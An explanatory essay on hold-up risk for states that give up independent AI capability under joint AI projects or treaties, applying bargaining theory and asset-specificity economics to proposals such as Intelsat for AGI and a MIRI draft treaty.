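# Hold-up risk for parties who give up independent AI capability under a joint agreement

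## What it means to give up independent AI capability under a joint agreement

In economics, hold-up means reopening agreed terms to take more from a party that has already made a commitment it cannot easily undo. Economists developed the idea for firms. For example, a supplier builds a plant next to its only customer, and the customer then asks for a lower price. States and companies could run the same risk if they agree to develop artificial intelligence together or to stop developing it, since either agreement may require some of them to give up the ability to build advanced AI on their own.

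Suppose a country has a frontier programme, meaning the staff and computers to train AI models about as capable as any in the world. It joins a project that several states own together. It closes its own programme, ships its chips to the project's data centre abroad, and receives a vote on how the project runs and a share of what it earns. Two years later the other members say they will cut both. They may be able to do this without breaking the agreement, for example if the text lets members revise the shares when a newcomer joins, or has no rule for an unexpected cost overrun. The country can refuse and leave, but its chips are in the project's data centre, its engineers have moved, and the last model it trained is two years old. So it will probably accept terms that it would have rejected before it signed.

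In economics, a party's outside option is what it would get by leaving for good. The country's outside option was good when it signed but had become poor by the time the others sought new terms. Renegotiation is any change to the terms after signing, and much of it is harmless because circumstances have changed and everyone prefers new terms. It becomes hold-up when one side gives way because its outside option has become too poor for it to leave. This can happen because the agreement is an incomplete contract, one that does not specify, or cannot enforce, what happens in every future situation.

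The main assets at stake are compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. A country that ships its chips abroad loses the use of them at home. Weights can be copied, so a country that hands them over loses little unless it also deletes every copy it has, and outsiders would find it hard to check that it had done so.

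The theory of hold-up goes back to Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, who argued in 1978 that an investment made for one partner earns a quasi-rent, the part of its return that the owner would lose by putting it to its next-best use. They added that the partner can try to capture the quasi-rent by threatening to walk away. Oliver Williamson described in the 1970s and 1980s how a party can choose among many possible partners before signing, but afterwards the two parties each have few alternatives. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, argued that when contracts are incomplete, ownership gives residual control rights, the right to decide about an asset in every matter the agreement leaves open. Whoever holds these rights has more to fall back on in a dispute, and so more reason to invest. A common remedy in this literature is for one firm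 to buy the other. States cannot do that, so they have to rely on safeguards short of a merger.

### Two proposals, and a name for several more

William MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", appeared in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and is named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can, and then superintelligence. It would have at least a short monopoly, so that the developers could slow down at dangerous moments, and no single country is supposed to end up in control. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the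 chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The rest would go to later members, who could include China and large companies, and to non-members in good standing. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the draft treaty text would prohibit any training run above 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used) without the project's approval and oversight. MacAskill expects to be wrong about many of the specifics. The whole arrangement would be interim, with definitive terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Members would therefore know when they joined that they would have to renegotiate, probably after years without frontier programmes of their own.

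The other plan has nearly the opposite purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which nobody would build superintelligence, jointly or alone, until they could do so safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its governing council, but the aim is for every state to join the coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every chip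 cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) to declared sites open to inspectors. The chips would stay on the member's own territory and could go on running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

A third label, "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory, covers several different plans. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described one facility that would centralise frontier training runs, overseen by a separate international inspectorate. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposed merging the existing frontier efforts into a single secure project. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for a European institution for trustworthy AI, costing €30–35 billion over three years. Hold-up of the kind in the opening example is a serious worry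 for the plans that gather all frontier training in one place. A new European laboratory would add to its members' capability, and they could keep whatever they already had.

### Stopping, dismantling and handing over

A party can give up independent capability by stopping a programme, promising never to start one, dismantling what it has, or handing its compute and staff to others. These steps differ considerably in how fully the party can reverse them.

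A country that merely stops keeps its chips and buildings, and some of its people. To restart, it must decide to do so and then catch up, which takes longer the longer it has been stopped. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a country with two-year-old methods would need about nine times the compute of a rival with current ones. The MIRI draft's limits on research would make a stopped country fall behind more slowly, because everyone else's methods would also improve more slowly. Keeping chips at inspected sites, however, would make restarting harder. Scher and colleagues want chips in few places partly so that others can watch them and, if necessary, disable them. A member that tried to restart against the will of the rest might therefore not get far, even with the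 chips still on its territory.

A country that has no frontier programme and promises never to start one gives up an option but no equipment. A single middle-sized country loses little by this, since US and Chinese AI capabilities are beyond the reach of any middle power acting alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Several such countries together lose more. MacAskill lists ways in which other democracies could press the United States to accept an international project at all, and one is to threaten to build their own, an "Airbus for AGI" (after the aircraft maker that European countries built up together). Once those countries have joined and promised not to train models outside the project, they can no longer make that threat with much force.

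Dismantling is the hardest to undo, at least if everyone does it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. They decided against requiring this because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI, and they accepted that a member could then break out faster. A country that scraps its own chips while the factories keep running can rebuild more easily, provided that someone will sell it new ones. In MacAskill's draft treaty, the ability to buy frontier chips is one of the benefits of membership, so if a member left, its former partners might get to decide whether it could rebuild.

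Chips that are handed over still exist and still work, but getting them back depends on the host, the member on whose territory they stand. No government can keep foreign engineers as it keeps machines, though after a few years abroad not all of them will want to go home. Handing chips over arguably creates a worse hold-up risk than dismantling them, because chips in the host's data centre, unlike scrapped ones, go on working for the members who want to change the terms. The project may also need the chips' former owner less each year.

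### What the other members can reopen

The country in the opening example faced a cut in its share and its vote. The other members could also have changed what the AI is for, whom it obeys and what it refuses to do. In MacAskill's plan, members' shares, their votes and the AI's goals can all change under the plan's own rules. Each member's profits depend on its investment, and its votes depend on its equity. A supermajority of members would decide on constraints on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and could also amend the treaty.

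Shares are the easiest of these to bargain over because they can be divided. A member that loses five percentage points of the profit can ask for money or cheaper access in return. Losing votes does more harm than it seems to at the time, because a member with fewer votes is less able to resist the others' further demands.

Members can hardly split the difference over the AI's goals. MacAskill suggests that the constraints should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If the stronger members wanted to drop that constraint, it is hard to see what half a concession would look like, or what payment would make up for it. The stakes are also higher than in a dispute over dividends. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill's colleagues take seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government,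 in which case the AI's goals would matter long after any dispute over dividends had ended. On the other hand, the plan does give the smaller members a say over these goals. The United States would run the project day to day, but the others would have real influence over a short list of decisions that includes this one. Whether that influence would survive a determined attempt to renegotiate it depends on voting rules and control.

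The MIRI draft has no profits to divide, but its parties could renegotiate many of its terms, including the training thresholds, the list of approved methods, and the exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues limit computation as a stand-in for capability because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it, and they expect the thresholds to need revision. Access is also at stake, because only parties to the treaty could own or operate large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending the ban open to debate, but one they mention is the creation of a globally monitored AI development project. If the coalition created one, its members would have to agree on the AI's purpose after years in which most of them had built nothing.

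### Agreements as of late 2026

No state or company appears to have given up frontier capability under a joint agreement. The agreements of the past few months require much less.

Several agreements set up talks or exchanges of information. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents, though Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents also agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither report mentions a limit on what either country may build. Britain and Canada will share information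 on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, under the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

Other texts are declarations or voluntary promises. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In October, the White House and leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) described as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. The Paris call for AI safety and security followed in November, with signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety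 and security*).

Two initiatives deal more directly with the physical inputs to AI. In November, the United States and nine partners in the Pax Silica group signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains. They will set up five working groups but impose no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). A month earlier, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to widen researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Of these initiatives, this plan comes closest to sharing compute, but wider access does not in itself require anyone to close an AI programme.

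In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a new intergovernmental body that China presents as a forum for international cooperation and governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). More ambitious schemes, with caps on training and registers of chips, were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage in April, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and they depended on verification technology that was not yet good enough.

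Some governments are building independent AI capability rather than giving it up. Canada is developing its own AI capacity to rely less on American technology companies, a policy that David Lametti, its ambassador to the United Nations, explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026). It has also signed the Paris call, renewed its partnership with Britain and formed an AI alliance with Germany (Hogg, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, September 2026).

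## How losing an outside option changes the terms in renegotiation

Suppose two members, A and B, could run a joint project worth 100 to them together, in any unit. Working alone, A would make 30 from its frontier programme and B would make 50 from its own. Cooperation therefore adds 20 to the 80 they could make separately, but they still have to agree on how to divide the 100.

Economists usually start from John Nash's solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash imagined two highly rational bargainers of equal skill, each with full knowledge of what the other wants, and set out conditions that their settlement should meet. They should never accept terms when other terms would suit both of them better. If they would pick a settlement from a list of options, they should still pick it from any shortened version of that list that includes it. And if their positions are the same, they should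 do equally well. Nash proved that the only settlement that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, where a party's gain is whatever it gets beyond what it would have without cooperation.

A split of 40 for A and 60 for B gives each a gain of 10, so the product of the gains is 100. A split of 45 and 55 gives gains of 15 and 5, so the product is 75. When the parties can pay each other money, and each values every extra unit about equally, Nash's solution splits the total gain in half.

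Call the project's value V and the two disagreement payoffs (what A and B get if they do not agree) dA and dB. The gain from agreeing is V − dA − dB. A gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the gain:

A's share = dA + (V − dA − dB)/2 = (V + dA − dB)/2

With the numbers above, A's share is (100 + 30 − 50)/2 = 40. A never collects the 30 it could make alone, but each unit of that 30 raises A's share by half a unit, and each unit B could make alone lowers it by the same amount.

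The formula works better for dividing money than for choosing the AI's goals. Nash handled indivisible goods by letting the parties draw lots for them, but governments are unlikely to choose a powerful AI's goals by lottery.

### A dismantles its programme

Suppose A and B sign an agreement that gives them 40 and 60. The project will run in B's data centres, so A dismantles its own programme while B keeps the means to continue alone. A's disagreement payoff falls from 30 to 5, and B's stays at 50. If B then reopens the terms, A gets (100 + 5 − 50)/2 = 27.5 and B gets 72.5. The project is still worth 100, so B gains the 12.5 that A loses.

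A now has less than the 30 it had before it joined. If A foresees this, it will not sign, and together the two lose the 20 that cooperation would have added. So B's ability to take more later can also hurt B.

The participation condition is therefore that A should sign only if it expects to end up with at least 30. If B's disagreement payoff is 50, A's can fall to 10 and A will still get 30 in a renegotiation, but 5 is too low. More generally, the gap between the two disagreement payoffs must not exceed 40. The gap was 20 at signing and rises to 45 once A has dismantled its capability.

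The condition is less strict if A is unsure whether B will reopen the terms. If A cares only about its average result, it should sign as long as it puts the chance of renegotiation below 80%, because at 80% it expects 40 − 0.8 × 12.5 = 30. This threshold depends heavily on the numbers. If A's disagreement payoff would fall to zero and B would learn enough from the project to make 60 alone, renegotiation would leave A with 20, and A should sign only if it thought the chance was below 50%. B could also persuade A to sign by paying it enough in advance.

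B may leave the terms alone to avoid damaging the relationship. Hart (2009), in *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, used the same rule for the split after hold-up but assumed that hold-up damages the relationship, so that the parties cooperate less and waste part of the project's value. If this destroyed 10% of the value in this example, B would get (90 + 50 − 5)/2 = 67.5, still more than the 60 it gets under the original terms, and A would get only 22.5. B would do better under the original terms only if hold-up destroyed more than a quarter of the project's value. Before A dismantled its capability, even a small loss would have deterred B.

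### If B gives up as much as A

Suppose instead that both close their programmes and each disagreement payoff falls by 25, to 5 for A and 25 for B. A's share is still (100 + 5 − 25)/2 = 40. Both would lose more if the talks failed, but neither's bargaining position has improved relative to the other's. A's share shrinks when its disagreement payoff falls by more than B's, whatever the combined fall.

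The split stays the same only if both parties lose the same absolute amount. If both lost the same proportion of what they could make alone, B could make only about 8 alone, and A's share of the joint project would rise to about 48. Even equal losses would leave both worse off if the project collapsed, because they could then make only 30 between them, down from 80.

A treaty that stops everyone's programme, such as the MIRI draft, is closer to this case than a project in one member's data centres. It would still not match exactly, because a country with a large AI industry has more to stop than a country with a small one.

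### The outside-option principle

The calculations so far have treated what A and B could make by leaving as their disagreement payoffs. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) raised a serious objection to this practice, which they called naive. They argued that an outside option doesn't affect the final deal unless someone would really take it.

The argument rests on a model of bargaining in which A proposes a split, B accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and they continue taking turns. Each round of delay makes the payoff worth less to both, so each offers the other just enough to make accepting as good as waiting. If the payoff loses a tenth of its value with every round, whoever goes first gets about 53 out of 100. As the rounds get shorter, this advantage disappears, and two equally patient parties split the project 50–50. If A were less patient, discounting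 the future at twice B's rate, it would get only about 33.

Suppose now that either party can leave for good after refusing an offer. B would not believe a threat by A to leave with 30, because A can expect about 50 by staying. B could leave with 50, but that is no better than what it gets by staying. So they split the project 50–50. When A dismantles its programme, its outside option falls from 30 to 5, but the split is still 50–50 because A would never have left for 30 anyway.

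*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) states the general rule that an outside option matters only if it is worth more than its owner would get by bargaining. If it is, the owner gets exactly its value and the other party gets the rest. For instance, if B could make 55 alone, B would get 55 and A would get 45, whether or not A had dismantled anything. A party loses nothing by giving up an outside option worth less than half the project.

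Some evidence supports the objection. In an experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, the principle predicted outcomes well compared with the conventional method. If it also held for states, much of the worry about dismantling would be misplaced.

The principle may not hold so neatly. In the example, B gets 50 from the project and could have had 50 without it, so it is hard to see why B would join. The principle also depends on the exact rules of the negotiation, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein acknowledged. It worried them that another model, though not strictly comparable, had led to strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

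The terms also depend on when a party can walk out. In the standard model, a party can leave only after hearing an offer from the other side, which therefore always gets a last chance to persuade it to stay. Watson and Wignall (2010), in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, analysed a game in which one party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. Several outcomes are then possible, depending on what the two expect to happen after a refusal. If B is the party that can leave, and both are very patient, their result allows A anything from 30 to 50 (half the total) before A dismantles its AI capability, and anything from 5 to 50 afterwards.

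### Who keeps operating during a dispute

The 50–50 split also depends on neither party earning anything while they bargain, which is often false. Economists call what a party can earn during bargaining an inside option. Muthoo (2009), in *Inside Options*, gives the example of someone selling a house, who can use it until the sale. By contrast, a worker who could take another job has an outside option, because taking the job ends the talks.

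An inside option belongs in Nash's formula as the disagreement payoff. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution as the costs of delay or the risk of breakdown become very small, provided the disagreement point is chosen properly. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explained that when a firm and its workers negotiate wages during a strike, this point is what each side receives while the strike lasts.

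This helps to explain the original deal between A and B. Each kept running its own programme while they negotiated, so 30 and 50 were inside options, which led to the 40–60 split. Once A has closed its programme, the result of a new dispute depends on what happens to the shared system during it. If the system stops and neither party has any other income, they split the project 50–50. If B can keep running the system, and this is worth 40 to B and nothing to A, then A gets (100 + 0 − 40)/2 = 30 and B gets 70.

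At 30, A has gained nothing by joining. If B could get 60 out of the system during the dispute, A's share would fall to 20. Losing its old programme would then hurt A even under the outside-option principle, because with the programme A could have left for 30, and B would have had to offer at least that much to keep it. With only 5 to fall back on, A would have to accept 20.

B's position is safer because it can still leave for 50. Suppose A ran the system, with 40 for A and nothing for B. The formula would give B only 30, but A would have to give B 50 to keep it from leaving.

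Bargaining power in a real project depends heavily on who can keep using the AI during a dispute. A strike can stop a factory because the factory needs its workers, but a host that has the chips and the model weights may need little day-to-day help from the other members to keep an AI system running. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would run the project, so it could probably keep using the system during a dispute unless the treaty and the technology prevented it. Under the MIRI draft, more members would have something to fall back on during a dispute, because each would still have its own chips at home.

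Even if nobody earns anything during the dispute, A's loss of its programme can matter because talks may collapse for reasons neither party controls, such as a change of government or a military crisis. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein showed that what each party would have after such a collapse then affects the bargaining, and that this effect grows as the risk of collapse rises relative to the cost of waiting. If the two weigh equally, A would get 45 with its old programme and 38.75 without it. If the risk of collapse weighs much more, A's share without the programme is close to the original figure of 27.5. For governments that fear a breakdown more than a delay, the simple calculation may therefore be more accurate than the 50–50 split.

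### The same distinction in the theory of ownership

Grossman, Hart and Moore's result that owners have more reason to invest also depends on whether an alternative is available during the talks or only by ending them. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, found that the result holds if managers can do other work while they negotiate. If taking another job ends the negotiation, it may be better if the person with an important investment to make does not own the asset. Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, also found that losing an asset can give a party more reason to invest.

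de Meza and Lockwood (2003), in *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, illustrated this with a skipper and a chef who run cruises together. The skipper can research a better route at a cost of 11, which raises their joint revenue from 80 to 100. If he owns the yacht, he could earn 60 alone after doing the research and 50 without it, while the chef could earn 20.

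If they can earn these amounts while they bargain, Nash's formula gives the skipper 70 with the research and 55 without it. The research gains him 15 and costs him 11, so he does it. If he can earn them only by leaving, his outside option is worth more than half the revenue either way, so he gets 60 with the research and 50 without it. The research then gains him only 10, which is less than it costs, so he doesn't do it.

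If the chef owns the yacht, she could earn 50 alone and the skipper could earn 20. Under the outside-option principle, she gets 50 and he gets the rest, which is 50 if he does the research and 30 if he doesn't. Because he does not own the yacht, he gains 20 from the research, which is enough for him to do it. Under Nash's formula, he would gain only 10 and would not do it.

De Meza and Lockwood thought that ownership discourages investment only in some cases. They showed that the standard result can return if some of the skipper's work improves the yacht itself, for example by altering the keel so that the yacht can enter more ports. If the chef owns the yacht, that part of the work strengthens her bargaining position against him. Engineers who improve another member's data centre would be in a similar position to the skipper.

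### More members, secrets and force

All these calculations are for two parties, and adding a third can make the outcome unpredictable. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein described an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and all three must agree. Unless a round of delay destroys more than half the cake's value, any division can be an equilibrium, including one that gives a player nothing. Theorists can restore a single prediction by assuming, for instance, that the players' strategies don't depend on earlier rounds, but that is a strong assumption to make about governments. MacAskill's plan has nine founding members, and a supermajority could change some terms without the consent of the rest.

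The model also assumes that B knows how much A has given up. B may not know this, because copies of model weights are easy to hide. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2013), in *Investments as Signals of Outside Options*, studied a seller who privately knows how much it could get on its own and a buyer who makes a single final offer. In their model, the two sometimes separate even though both would have done better together.

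The same could happen to A and B. Suppose that A could make either 5 (weak) or 25 (strong) alone, and only A knows which. If B offers 25, A accepts and B keeps 75. If B offers 5, a weak A accepts and B keeps 95, but a strong A leaves and B gets only the 50 it can make alone. B does better on average with the low offer if it thinks A is more than about 56% likely to be weak, but making that offer risks losing the project. A also has a reason to look stronger than it is, which would make any promise to dismantle harder to trust.

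Finally, B might be able to make A's position worse. Nash later extended his theory to let each party commit, before bargaining, to what it will do if they fail to agree. B then gains by threatening anything that would hurt A more than it hurts B. If B could credibly threaten to disable A's remaining computers, and doing so would lower A's disagreement payoff by 20, to −15, and B's by 5, to 45, A's share would drop from 27.5 to 20. Such threats are hard to make believable because B would also lose by carrying them out.

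*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory and can go to war instead of agreeing. Land gained in one round improves a state's odds of winning a war in the next, and neither state can commit not to demand more once it is stronger. If the odds shift gradually, there is no war, and one state gives up land in a series of small concessions. These may end in a rough balance or, if extra land improves the odds enough, in the near-elimination of the weaker state. But if one concession would shift the odds sharply, for example by letting an army across a river, the state facing the demand may prefer to fight at once. Closing a frontier AI programme all at once could shift the balance in the same way, so a country under pressure to do it might resist even if it would accept the same loss spread over time.

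## Investments that lock members into a joint AI project

In the example, A's disagreement payoff fell from 30 to 5 when it dismantled its programme. How far a real member's payoff would fall depends on what it has put into the project and what those assets would be worth elsewhere. Economists call an investment relationship-specific if it is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it.

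Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) illustrated hold-up risk with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. The owner rents the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 for running it. If moved elsewhere, the press would earn only $1,000 a day after running costs. The quasi-rent is the extra $3,000 a day the owner earns from the publisher ($5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000).

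The publisher may not be able to take the whole $3,000 a day. If a second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, the first can push the rent down only to just above $3,500, taking almost $2,000 a day from the owner. Without the second publisher, the whole $3,000 is at risk, because the owner would accept anything above $2,500 rather than move the press. The publisher doesn't need a monopoly to do this. The owner may have had dozens of publishers to choose from before installing the press, but moving it is now expensive.

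A gets 40 under the original terms and could make only 5 outside the project, so 35 of its 40 is at risk. B took 12.5 of that 35 in the renegotiation. A would be safer if another project wanted the same chips and researchers, as the second publisher wanted the press. MacAskill's proposed ban on frontier training outside the project would make such demand unlikely. A's chips could still run existing models for other customers, but that might pay less.

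### From many possible partners to one

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) used the term "fundamental transformation" for this narrowing of choices after the parties sign a contract. Once the winning supplier has bought equipment and trained staff for a buyer, the losing bidders can no longer compete with it on equal terms. If the work needs no special investment, the transformation doesn't happen, and the winner keeps the contract only by matching its rivals' offers.

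A country with a frontier programme might at first be able to join a project led by the United States, join a group of middle powers, or carry on alone. Two years after it joins one project, other projects will have chosen their hardware and divided up their shares, and the country will have less to offer them.

Williamson expected the transformation to affect both sides in many cases, because the buyer can't easily replace the supplier either. Klein and colleagues thought it might even be more realistic for the press owner to hold up the publisher, for instance by claiming the machine had broken down. In a joint AI project, A may have this kind of power at first but could lose it quickly, because its chips get older, its researchers teach B's researchers what they know, and the project keeps a copy of any software A contributes. A member that supplies something the project needs continually,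 such as electricity or chipmaking machines, should keep its bargaining power for longer.

### Kinds of specific investment

Williamson distinguished four kinds of asset specificity: site, physical, human and dedicated. Klein's *Asset specificity and holdups* lists two more from Williamson's later work, timing and brand names. All but brand names have an obvious counterpart in AI.

Site specificity arises because some assets are too expensive to move. Two firms that build next to each other have to deal with each other for as long as the buildings last, and the foreign owners of a data centre are tied to its host country in the same way. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tracks the largest US data centres with satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power (a gigawatt is about the output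 of a large nuclear power plant). Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this. The other $14 billion, nearly a third, goes on things that mostly have to stay where they are, such as the building, the cooling and the land. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites research that puts this share at only about a fifth. It also points out that a government finds it easier to regulate, inspect and negotiate with an organisation that has sunk capital in its territory. The same is presumably true when the organisation is another state.

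Equipment has physical specificity when it could be moved but suits only one use. Williamson's example is the specialised dies used to make a component. The buyer can protect itself by owning the dies, because it can then take them to another supplier. A could likewise keep legal title to its chips, but it would still depend on the host to return them. Any software that A had tuned to the project's chips and network would also need work before it ran well elsewhere.

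Human specificity grows as people learn on the job. Researchers who join the project bring general skills, but much of what they learn there will concern the project's own systems and colleagues. Williamson also thought personal ties could restrain hold-up, because people who have worked together for years may refuse to exploit a contract's wording in ways that violate its spirit. Such ties might help in a laboratory staffed from several countries, but the researchers probably wouldn't be the ones renegotiating the treaty.

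Dedicated assets are ordinary capacity that nobody would have built without one particular customer. Economists' standard example is the capacity that Fisher Body added to make car bodies for General Motors. A member might build a power plant or a chip factory for the project. The power plant doesn't look very risky at the moment, because other customers want the electricity. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that a site with power ready for AI chips will find demand whatever the power costs. But customers can pull out, as OpenAI did from an expansion of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A chip factory would be riskier if the treaty allowed only the project to buy the factory's best chips.

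A party is more exposed to hold-up when it can't wait. Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A newspaper has to come out on the day, whereas a book publisher plans further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country. An outside owner of a newspaper's press could credibly threaten to remove it, even if the threat were illegal, because a stoppage of a few days would cost the newspaper so much.

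A member that can cut off the chips or the power in the middle of a training run can make a similar threat. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. They estimate that opening one a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. A developer racing a rival could lose much more. A favourable court ruling a year after the cutoff may be of little use.

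### What a member could take out again

If A left, it would recover little of what it had spent on the site, because it could sell its part of the building only to the host or to a buyer the host accepted.

Chips are easier to sell, but they age fast. Data-centre operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If chips lost value steadily over that time, they would lose between a third and two-thirds of it in two years. A treaty could also shrink the resale market, as the MIRI draft would by restricting who may own large clusters.

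A's researchers take their knowledge with them when they leave the joint project, but it helps A only if they come home to a laboratory that can use it and has enough compute for their work.

Model weights keep their value best at first, because A can leave with a working copy. However, Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a copy running in a local data centre falls behind if it loses access to its provider. How much A could salvage therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI is improving when A leaves.

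### How fast an abandoned programme falls behind

A programme that stops completely falls one month further behind the frontier every month, unless it can learn from others. Chinese developers, who never stopped, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has varied between four and 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Estimates from this year are similar. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity the lag was about four months. In April, CAISI had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the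 gap might reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

A country that stopped for two years would be more than three times as far behind as China has been on average. It might also find it harder to catch up, because Chinese companies kept their staff and went on training models throughout, while a former member would have to start again. Its former partners might also refuse to sell it chips or let it use their models.

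Published research and open-weight models, which anyone can download, would help A. Since January, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. As long as someone keeps releasing open-weight models, they limit how far behind A can fall in the AI it uses, but A would still have to relearn how to train a frontier model.

To add this process to the numerical example, suppose that A's ability to work alone, worth 30 when it signs, loses half its value every year. It is worth 15 after one year and 7.5 after two. If B reopened the terms after one year, A would get 32.5, but after two years it would get only 28.75. After about 19 months, A's disagreement payoff falls below 10, and reopening the terms would leave A worse off than if it had never joined. The rate of decline is invented, but if A's capability loses value at a similar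 rate, B gains by waiting to reopen the terms.

### How long rebuilding takes

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites construction times of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre built so far and 12 months for the fastest planned site of a gigawatt or more. The 12-month figure matches the target for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Quartz (2026) described as the fastest of five gigawatt-scale sites expected this year.

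Most projects take longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a typical large project takes from approval to its first running chips, and found large differences between countries:

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
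|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These estimates are uncertain and exclude early planning and land permits. The figure for the Emirates also excludes any delays from this year's war with Iran.

In most of the United States, the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, but the average wait for power is four years (Lovely 2026, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*). Developers can save a year or more by generating their own power on site. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and that one of the biggest manufacturers has sold out through 2028.

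The chips normally arrive at the end of construction. A country that shipped its chips abroad but kept the building and the grid connection could therefore restart much sooner than one that gave up the whole site, provided someone would sell it new chips. Otherwise it would also need chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists expanding chip production and building large data centres among the things that make AI projects take longer.

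Suppose a country leaves after two years and then needs 34 months, the British figure, to open a new data centre. Its own methods would by then be nearly five years old. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, it would need about 200 times as much compute as a rival with current methods to reach the same capability. If it matched the four-month record for opening a data centre, it would need only about 13 times as much. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that the country learned nothing from anyone else in the meantime.

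### Investments that members don't make

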